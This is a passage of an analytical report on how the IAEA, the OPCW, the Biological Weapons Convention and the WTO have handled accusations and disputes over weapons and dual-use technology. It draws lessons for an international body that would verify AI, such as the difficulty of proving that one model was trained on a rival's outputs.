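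The inspectors' findings have been more reliable than the Board's willingness to act on them. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Council. This was defensible because South Korea had cooperated and the amounts were very small, but Iran could reasonably ask whether an American ally had received gentler treatment. The agency has also avoided some confrontations. After North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, no Director General had formally demanded another by the time Fisher and Mayhew wrote, even when Syria restricted access after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

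The nuclear system's remedies have a weaker record. Fisher and Mayhew count six countries that the IAEA Board had reported to the UN Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania had asked for an inspection of its own former regime's work, and Libya had already agreed to give up its programme, so the Board reported both only for information. Iraq disarmed under inspection after losing a war. Only the Iran case, between 2006 and 2015, came close to the intended sequence, in which a finding leads to sanctions, which lead to a settlement. That worked while Russia, China and the West wanted roughly the same thing. The second report on Iran, in September 2026, is largely symbolic because two of Iran's partners can veto any penalty (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

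A quarrel over AI between the United States and China would start in a worse position, since either could veto its own punishment.

### What an AI inspector could measure

Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over anyone who would inspect AI, because they can weigh what they are looking for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships out 60. It should have 80 left. If inspectors measure 77, give or take 1, then more material is missing than measurement error can explain. The standard agreement requires the agency to report the amount unaccounted for and the limits of its accuracy.

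The quantities also show how serious a case is. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. No comparable conversion exists for AI. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, but nobody can say how much of a model's ability that many exchanges would transfer.

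Copying a model also leaves nothing missing from the inventory, because the owner still has the original. Inspectors could find a large undeclared data centre by counting its chips and measuring its electricity use, but they would learn much less about what the chips were doing. North Korea's plutonium carried traces of its history that the government could not easily fake. A model may carry traces of the outputs it learned from, but there is still no agreed test for them. Evidence can also disappear faster, since a laboratory can delete its training logs in seconds, while North Korea needed weeks to unload its reactor.

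Some nuclear rules would suit AI fairly well. The IAEA must protect the industrial secrets it learns, and a state can ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its premises instead of giving them a copy. A laboratory could let inspectors examine a model's weights the same way.

Paragraph 19 would be much harder to adapt for AI. It works because an honest state can usually account for its uranium, so failing to do so is suspicious. An honest AI laboratory could not prove today that it had never trained on a rival's outputs. If an AI body could report any state whose laboratories it was "not able to verify", it would have to report nearly every member with a serious AI industry, including those that had done nothing wrong.

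## How have the chemical and biological weapons treaties handled accusations?

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention impose similar bans, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which opened when the treaty took effect in 1997. The biological treaty, in force since 1975, has a support office of about four people in Geneva. Both treaties let one state accuse another, whereas in the nuclear system the inspectors often raise doubts themselves. The difference between the two treaties' records is reasonable evidence of what an AI body would gain from having its own investigators.

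### Questions with a ten-day deadline

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask that state directly for clarification. The other state has ten days to send enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how that information resolves it. Members should try this first "whenever possible", but they keep the right to request an inspection without doing so.

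In October 2021, 45 states put four questions to Russia about the 2020 nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Two days later, Russia sent its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden under the same article, and it later circulated a critical assessment of their answers (Russian Federation, 2021). The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia's reply did not attempt to answer the four questions. The deadline led both sides to reply, but nobody at this stage of the process has the authority to judge whether an answer is good enough.

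An accuser can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, to get an answer from the accused state. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the accused state again has ten days to reply. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can ask the Council to seek further clarification, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. Either session can recommend measures.

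Five European states took this route in March 2026, after concluding that epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, killed Navalny in a Russian prison in 2024. Russia responded two days before the deadline (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). It had already dismissed the claims as "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). Britain said the Director-General had confirmed that the Convention does cover epibatidine (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Russia's legal argument is weak because the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, whether or not it is on the Convention's lists.

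France sent another note in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). The European Union did not need the OPCW's agreement to impose sanctions, and in July it sanctioned six Russians involved in developing chemical weapons, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny's poisoning* (2026).

### The inspection nobody has requested

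A state can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, without asking questions first. The accuser may name any place under the accused state's control, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Director-General only has to give the accused state 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part, so if both have seats, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. Under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, an inspection instead needs 30 of 51 votes in favour.

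The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. It can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, although they can monitor traffic leaving the site in the meantime. Together with the advance notice of the inspection, this gives the state about five days, which is too short to hide a factory but probably long enough to clean out a small laboratory.

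No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. Diplomats and scholars usually give several explanations:

- The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a method of surveillance.
- If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim vindication. The Council must then consider whether the accuser abused its right, and may ask it to pay part of the bill.
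- The accused state can retaliate with a request to inspect the accuser's own sites.
- Each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

Relations with the accused state matter too. After Russia rejected Western governments' questions in 2021, Meier and Kelle (2021) wrote that governments had to weigh the need to clarify the attack on Navalny against the risk of further alienating Moscow and its allies. Governments have also found that they can obtain technical evidence more easily by inviting the OPCW to examine samples on their own territory.

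### Good offices and the World Court

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers doubts about compliance in Article IX and disputes about what the treaty means or how it applies in *Article XIV*. Under Article XIV, the states concerned must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and they can go to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The Executive Council may offer its good offices, call on the parties to start the procedure they have chosen, and recommend a time limit for it. A draft AI treaty borrows this role for its own council (If Anyone Builds It, *Article XI*).

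Even if a state refuses to go to court, the article also lets the Council or the Conference ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The dispute over whether the Convention covers epibatidine would suit this procedure quite well, since the court could answer that question without deciding who killed Navalny. The opinion would not bind Russia, but Russia would find its argument harder to repeat.

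### Salisbury and the joint inquiry

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain demanded an explanation from Russia by the end of the next day. Russia replied that Britain should have used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and allowed ten days. Britain did not have to use the article, but ignoring it gave Russia a complaint about procedure that it has used ever since.

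Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the organisation's staff help a member on request. The visit did not need Russia's consent because the victims and the contaminated places were in England. The team took its own samples and sent them to independent laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain did not ask the team to find out who had used it.

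On 4 April, before those results were out, Russia asked the Executive Council to back a joint British-Russian inquiry with the OPCW's help. The proposal needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members, but only six voted for it, with 15 against and 17 abstaining. Britain called the proposal perverse, while Russia's ambassador added the abstentions to the votes in favour and said that 23 countries had declined to side with the West.

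A joint inquiry can make findings harder to reject, but Britain had little reason to accept one in which Russia, the main suspect, would have helped write the findings. The commission that investigated the North Sea shooting of 1904 avoided this problem by including admirals from three other countries. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had handled a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Russia has equally little reason to accept the conclusion of a British inquiry.

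### Naming the culprits in Syria

The OPCW began to name perpetrators because of chemical attacks in Syria. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the Director-General can set up a fact-finding mission into serious allegations without special permission, and one began work on Syria in 2014. The mission could report that an attack had involved chlorine or sarin, but not who was responsible. The UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team that could identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, after the team had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack.

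Britain then asked the OPCW's members to give the organisation this power themselves. They agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). The resulting Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, and chlorine in a third that hit a hospital, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

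In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office (Oman Observer). No member had received such a penalty before (Newsday).

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Executive Council | Joint inquiry into Salisbury | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| June 2018 | Conference | Let the OPCW name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 71 |
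| July 2020 | Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to comply | 29 | 3 | 28 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 68 |

Abstentions count against a proposal in the Executive Council, as they do when CERN's Council votes on a new programme. The Conference requires a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against, so abstentions don't count. If the Conference had counted the 34 abstentions in 2021, the suspension would have needed 91 votes and failed by four. An AI body that copied the Conference's rule could punish a member while many others stayed neutral.

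The suspension did not change Syria's behaviour much. President Bashar al-Assad's government kept obstructing inspectors until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Assad had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision (DW). The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded first, but Abdulghany points out that 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open. The Conference had allowed an exception in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which says that it "does not create any precedent for the future". Rewarding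 cooperation early was sensible, since the new government had inherited the weapons and needed help to destroy them. On 24 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, commended that cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### Accusations over Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", according to Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. Ukraine then invited technical assistance visits, the first of which confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples from an incident on 20 September 2024 in the Dnipropetrovsk region (OPCW (2025)). The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare. Reports in February and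 June 2025 also found CS, the June report in grenade shells, soil, vegetation and the remains of a drone (The Sun Malaysia).

None of these reports named a culprit. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW's staff said their task was "never to look at where the grenades came from". RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* suggests a more formal route under Article X, which entitles a state to emergency help if an enemy has used tear gas against it in war. Asking for this help also starts an OPCW investigation.

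Meanwhile, Ukraine has conducted its own investigation of the September 2024 incident, which the OPCW published at Ukraine's request in November 2026 (Ukrinform, *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). In the 79-page report, Ukraine blames Russian troops. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, wrote that the OPCW considered Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards, and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Good handling shows that nobody tampered with a sample after its collection, but does not establish who fired the grenade.

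Russia has also asked for a technical visit to examine its claims that Ukraine has used toxic chemicals. On 25 November its deputy representative said a visit was under discussion, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If it takes place, the OPCW will have evidence from both sides' territory.

### Did attribution politicise the OPCW?

Russia and its partners object that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to name perpetrators, and that members should have amended the treaty instead of granting that power by vote. At the 2021 Conference, Russia led an attempt to remove the attribution team's work from the OPCW's annual report, and Laos called the team "outside the mandate" of the Convention (The Trench, *OPCW*). Critics add that the team investigated attacks in Syria largely without visiting the sites. They also cite the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, because two former inspectors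 publicly disputed the OPCW's conclusions about it.

In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the Executive Council for the fourth year in a row, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia (UNN). Tarabrin complained that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the seats (Vesti). A bloc of that size can stop any substantive Council decision, since 14 members are enough to block one, but it would need 28 to pass one.

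Supporters of attribution reply that if a body can identify sarin but cannot say who dropped it, it protects the attacker. The OPCW's attribution team worked from outside Syria because Assad's government would not cooperate. The team has also blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, so it has not attributed every attack in Syria to the government. On Douma, the OPCW answered that the two former inspectors had seen only part of the evidence. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), the Director-General defended the experts he had sent to Ukraine after some delegations questioned the methods of the first visit.

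The timing also weakens the critics' case, because members were already badly divided when they voted for attribution in June 2018. Russia had vetoed the joint team in 2017, and the Council had split over Salisbury in April 2018. The undeclared weapons found since Assad fell support the OPCW's old claim that Syria's declaration was incomplete, though they do not prove who carried out each attack. The critics are right that the decision hurt consensus. Members used to adopt most decisions by consensus, but since 2018 they have voted far more often, even on the budget.

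### Two consultations without a finding

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, but the United States rejected it in 2001. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*).

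Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention only commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Members later agreed that any of them could call a formal meeting to do this. Cuba was the first to call one, in 1997. It said that an American government plane had released crop-eating insects called *Thrips palmi* while crossing the island on 21 October 1996. Cuban farmers found the insects in potato fields about two months later. The United States said the plane was a crop-duster on its way to Colombia, and that the pilot had released smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see him. It also said the insects were already spreading through the Caribbean and could have arrived naturally.

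The members met in Geneva in August 1997, ten months after the flight. The British chairman, Ian Soutar, invited written comments, and most of the governments that replied saw no link between the plane and the insects. In December he reported that the members could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. Nobody had collected insects from the fields on the members' behalf or compared them with those on neighbouring islands.

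Russia called the second meeting in 2022, as Alix Renaudin's *The international settlement of disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries said the laboratories monitored diseases and that American money had helped make them safer. Nearly 90 states attended that September and worked by consensus, so either side could block a report that favoured the other. The final report recorded the states' positions but contained no agreed conclusion.

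A visit to the laboratories might have narrowed the dispute but could not easily have ended it, because a laboratory may lawfully keep dangerous germs for medicine or defence. Inspectors would have had to judge what the scientists intended to do with them. AI investigators would often have the same problem with dual-use models.

Russia then turned to Article VI, which lets a state complain to the Security Council and obliges members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. It asked for a commission of all 15 Council members. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three permanent members' vetoes.

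The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, with experts from a list that governments supply. But this power does not cover a suspected weapons programme, which is what Russia alleged.

### What permanent investigators add

The OPCW had staff in Salisbury about two weeks after the poisoning and published its results within six weeks. It already had sampling procedures, trained inspectors and a network of laboratories, so Britain and Russia did not have to negotiate these during the dispute. OPCW staff also kept the unanswered questions about Syria open for more than a decade, and knew where to look when a new government let them in. By contrast, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had to meet for each accusation and rely on what the accuser and the accused chose to present.

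Permanent staff cannot enter a country without its consent or make governments accept their findings. Challenge inspections were meant to solve the problem of access, but they have been little use to governments afraid to demand them. Visits at the victim's invitation have worked better, because the victim controls the evidence and the suspect cannot veto the visit.

An AI body could offer such visits fairly cheaply. Canada could have invited a team to examine its export-permit system after the November breach, and the United States could let one check Anthropic's logs against the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba. Those logs would show who sent the prompts and what Claude answered. To learn whether Alibaba trained a model on the answers, the team would also need Alibaba's records, which would require an invitation from China.

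## What happened when disputes over technology exports reached the World Trade Organization?

A state that thinks another has broken a trade agreement can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) without the other's permission. Every member, including the United States and China, accepts this compulsory jurisdiction on joining. Two complaints about dual-use technology have tested the system, but neither has produced a ruling. China complained about American chip controls, and South Korea complained about Japanese controls on chemicals used to make chips.

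### From complaint to penalty

When the WTO opened in 1995, it took over the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty from 1947. Under GATT's old procedure, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the loser could block it. The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that, under the 1995 rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies when a complainant asks for a panel to hear the case or for permission to retaliate.

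A defendant can still delay a panel by one meeting. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot block the panel on its own.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets a time limit for each step:

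| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments talk in private | The complainant can ask for a panel after 60 days, or 20 if the case is urgent |
| Panel | Three independent experts judge the complaint | Six months as a rule, and nine at most from the panel's creation |
| Adoption | The ruling takes effect unless all members reject it or a party appeals | 60 days |
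| Appeal | Three of seven appeal judges review points of law | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most |
| Compliance | The loser changes its law or policy | A "reasonable period", normally up to 15 months |
| Retaliation | The winner withdraws trade benefits worth as much as the harm it suffers | Permission within 30 days of the end of that period; up to 60 if the loser disputes the amount |

The two sides can settle at any point. The WTO's Director-General may offer good offices or mediation, which can continue while the panel works. A complainant can pause the panel's work for up to 12 months. If the pause lasts longer, the panel loses its authority.

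Cases often take much longer than the timetable in the rules. South Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines began in August 2013, and the deadline for compliance came in December 2017, according to the Cato Institute (2019). The panel stage alone took 779 days, from when the panel was created to when its report was published. A complaint about a particular AI chip could easily last longer than the chip's commercial life.

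Retaliation usually means higher tariffs on the losing country's goods. The European Union, for example, won permission to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. But the WTO normally awards nothing for harm done before the compliance deadline, so a country can break a rule for several years without penalty. Retaliation is also a weak tool for a small country, whose tariffs would hardly hurt a large economy.

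### An appeals bench with no judges

Members made rulings almost automatic in 1995, but they still appoint judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, by consensus. One member can therefore keep it empty. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed an appeal, as the EU (2026) reminded other members in April. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the group's 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States refused again.

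The United States argues that the judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint deserves an answer, because WTO rules forbid judges to add to members' obligations. But the lack of appeal judges also lets the United States escape rulings unrelated to those examples.

A gap in the World Trade Organization's rules lets a party block a panel's ruling by appealing it. Members cannot adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, and the appeal never ends because the Appellate Body has no judges. Diplomats call this appealing "into the void".

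The United States did this in February 2026, after losing a case that China had brought over clean-energy tax credits. The credits paid a bonus to projects that used only American steel and iron and a rising share of American-made components. The United States did not deny that the bonus broke WTO rules, but argued that it protected public morals, including American norms against unfair competition, forced labour and theft.

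On 30 January the panel rejected that defence. Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void* that the panel examined the law and the speeches of the politicians behind it, and found that the politicians had talked about energy security and manufacturing. A project with foreign steel could also still claim the basic credit, which would be odd if Congress had objected to the steel on moral grounds. The panel gave the United States until 1 October to withdraw the bonus, according to Zhou in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) replied that existing WTO rules could not deal with China's excess industrial capacity.

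The United States appealed on 23 February, so the October deadline never became binding. The next day it blocked the appointment of Appellate Body judges for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth 2026). Members have now appealed more than thirty rulings to the non-functioning body, and Naidu notes that developing countries made more than half of those appeals. Any government that loses a case can therefore avoid a binding ruling, whether or not it helped block the appointment of judges.

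Under a substitute arrangement dating from 2020, some members have agreed to send appeals against each other to arbitrators, whose awards are binding. China and the European Union both belong. In July 2025 arbitrators found that Chinese court orders stopping holders of telecoms patents from suing abroad had broken WTO rules. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement would not cover an appeal over its chip controls.

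A general repair of the WTO's dispute system looks distant. In 2022 ministers promised talks aimed at having a working system by 2024, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reported that by September 2026 members had agreed they needed to relearn the system's history. At an October session they discussed making panel reports final, which would stop appeals from blocking rulings without requiring new appointments to the Appellate Body.

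### Who decides what national security requires?

Even a working appeals bench would face a harder problem with chips, because GATT has a security exception. Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, even if that means departing from its GATT obligations. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A state may also withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security.

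Governments avoided testing the clause for decades. Then Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel therefore had no authority to continue. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed with Russia on this point.

In April 2019 the panel ruled that it could review the claim, and divided the work between itself and the state:

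- The panel decides whether a war or other emergency exists, and whether the state acted during it.
- The state chooses which essential security interests to protect, but must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for the panel to follow.
- The state decides what is necessary, provided that the measure could plausibly protect those interests.

Although Russia had described the emergency only in vague terms, it won the case under this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the ruling.

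In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump had imposed in 2018. The United States had argued that a worldwide glut threatened the metal industries on which its defence relied, but the panels held that a glut was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, and kept the tariffs.

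Since 2024 it has asked members to declare that no panel may review a state's use of Article XXI. Panels would only record that the state had invoked the clause. Naidu points out that this reading needs support from only three-quarters of the members.

The words "which it considers" give each state some freedom to judge for itself. The United States applies them to the whole clause, so that the state also decides whether an emergency exists. On that reading, the list of three situations would restrict nothing, and it is hard to see why the negotiators wrote it. A country could also escape almost any trade rule by mentioning security. An American negotiator warned of this in 1947, saying that the clause must not become a cover for commercial measures.

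Both sides can find support in an early case. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences that treated Eastern Europe more strictly than other destinations. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 (Jaffe, 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). They accepted the security defence with almost no scrutiny, which helps the American argument. But they did vote on whether the United States had met its obligations, which would have been unnecessary if the United States could judge that for itself.

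The practical case for the American position is stronger than the legal one. A panel of three trade experts has no intelligence service, and the accused state can lawfully withhold its best evidence. A government that believes an export control prevents an attack is also unlikely to lift it just because a panel disagrees. However, a state with a real security problem can easily pass the 2019 test, as Russia did. The test mainly rules out weak claims, such as the American claim that an emergency justified tariffs on steel from Norway, a military ally.

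As a compromise, WTO rules also let a member complain that a measure has deprived it of expected trade benefits, even if the measure is lawful. If the member wins, the other side may keep the measure, but the panel recommends an adjustment acceptable to both, which can include compensation. A panel could therefore estimate the lost trade without deciding whether the security threat was real. This would suit a country that mainly wanted payment, but China wants to buy the chips.

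### China's complaint over American chips

China filed its case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. China's main claims rest on two GATT rules. Article I requires a member to treat every other member as well as it treats its most favoured trading partner, and the controls were stricter for China than for most countries. Article XI bans most export restrictions other than taxes.

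China added claims under the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. For example, it argued that the controls stopped patent owners from selling or licensing their patents. It also objected that the American rules applied to goods made outside the United States with American technology, and so forced other countries to enforce a policy they had not chosen. More broadly, it accused the United States of using security as a cover for protecting its technological lead.

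The United States agreed to consultations but said that national security issues were "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. The United States let Taiwan join the talks because of Taiwan's large share of the chip market, but refused to let Russia join, citing the invasion of Ukraine.

China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, to cover later American rules, though it could have asked for a panel within months. The case had still not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026, and USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending. The United States has meanwhile continued to tighten its controls, including with the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

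Jaffe calls the legal merits "a surprisingly close call". No panel has decided whether a security-based export control breaks Article I, and the United States could invoke Article XXI to defend a breach of either article. It would probably argue that advanced chips indirectly supply China's armed forces. China would reply that most of the chips go to commercial data centres, and the panel would have to decide how indirect a military supply can be and still qualify. The steel rulings would make it harder for the United States to call technological rivalry an emergency.

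China probably has several reasons for not taking the case further. The United States could block a ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. If China lost, the United States would gain a precedent for its controls. Winning could also be awkward for China, because since 2023 it has placed its own licensing controls on gallium, germanium and several rare earths, citing national security. Any limit that a panel put on the security exception would apply to those controls too.

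### South Korea's complaint over Japanese chemicals

The Japanese case, DS590, went further. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to print and etch circuits, and of fluorinated polyimide, which is used in displays. Japanese exporters, who could previously cover several years of sales with one bulk licence, now needed separate licences.

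Japan said it was worried about South Korea's management of sensitive goods. The worry had some basis, since hydrogen fluoride is also used to make the nerve agent sarin. But in 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. Japan strongly objected to the ruling, and many Koreans saw the controls as retaliation.

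South Korea requested consultations in September 2019. It halted the case on 22 November so the two governments could talk, and on the same day suspended its plan to leave a military intelligence agreement with Japan. It also fixed the weaknesses Japan had named in South Korea's export controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan's Export Restrictions WTO Dispute Rekindled... Government Requests Panel Establishment*. When Japan still offered no solution, South Korea resumed the case in June 2020.

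Japan blocked the first request for a panel on 29 June (Cho, *Decision on Establishing Panel for Japan's Export Restrictions at WTO Next Month*). The United States supported Japan and said the WTO could not review Japan's security claim (Monicken (2020), *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception*). But neither country could block the panel at the next meeting, on 29 July. A diplomat quoted in WTO Center's *WTO launches panel on Japan South Korea chip material feud* expected no conclusion for several years because the WTO had no working appeals bench. The panel never issued a report.

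A change in South Korean policy ended the dispute. On 6 March 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government proposed that South Korean companies, instead of Japanese companies, should pay the forced labourers. The same day, the two trade ministries announced that South Korea would halt the WTO case while they discussed the controls, as reported in Inquirer Business' *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*.

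Officials from both ministries then met for three days. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced the result on 16 March, the day Yoon met Japan's prime minister in Tokyo. Japan accepted that South Korea had improved its export controls, and it restored the bulk licences. South Korea promised to withdraw its complaint and formally did so on 24 March.

The timing suggests that the labour proposal did more to settle the case than South Korea's improved export controls, which were the official reason. South Korea said in 2020 that it had fixed the problems, but Japan agreed only in 2023, ten days after the proposal. The technical talks were still useful, because they let Japan lift its own controls without admitting that it had imposed them for another reason. South Korea could also bargain with its WTO complaint, which it paused, resumed and finally withdrew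 in return.

### Coordinating controls without a judge

Japan and South Korea also belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It could not settle their dispute because it has no procedure for doing so. Members set common lists of controlled items by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. If one refuses a licence to export certain sensitive items and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second must tell the other members within 60 days, but it does not have to cancel the sale.

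The Wassenaar Arrangement is much looser than COCOM, the Western arrangement it replaced in 1996, under which any member could veto a sale to the Soviet bloc. Adding items to Wassenaar's control lists requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new entries. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies have agreed among themselves on some controls on chips and quantum computers.

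Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise not to obstruct genuine civilian trade or target any state or group of states. China is not a member, and the WTO is the only place it can complain if they break that promise. Jaffe argues that the long history of such arrangements makes export controls look legitimate at the WTO, and that China will find this difficult to overcome. China has tried to use this history to its advantage by pointing out in its complaint that the American control list had about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements.

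### Did litigation change what governments did?

WTO rulings have often changed ordinary trade policy. In an older brochure, the WTO put compliance at about 90%, and more than half of complaints ended in a settlement without a panel. Even a case about strategic materials can succeed. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China defended the limits mainly as conservation measures, lost in 2014, and removed its export quotas the next year.

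Unlike DS615, that case had the advantages of a working appeals bench and a respondent, China, that did not invoke the security exception. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, it did cite security, and the two governments bargained directly without waiting for a panel to rule on which restrictions were lawful. That autumn China agreed to suspend its newest controls for a year, while the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

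There is little sign that litigation changed the controls in the two chip cases. American restrictions grew after China complained, and Japan kept its restrictions until South Korea acted on the forced labour dispute. The complaints made both defendants answer specific charges and gave the complainants something to bargain with, but South Korea gained far more than China because Japan wanted better relations with it.

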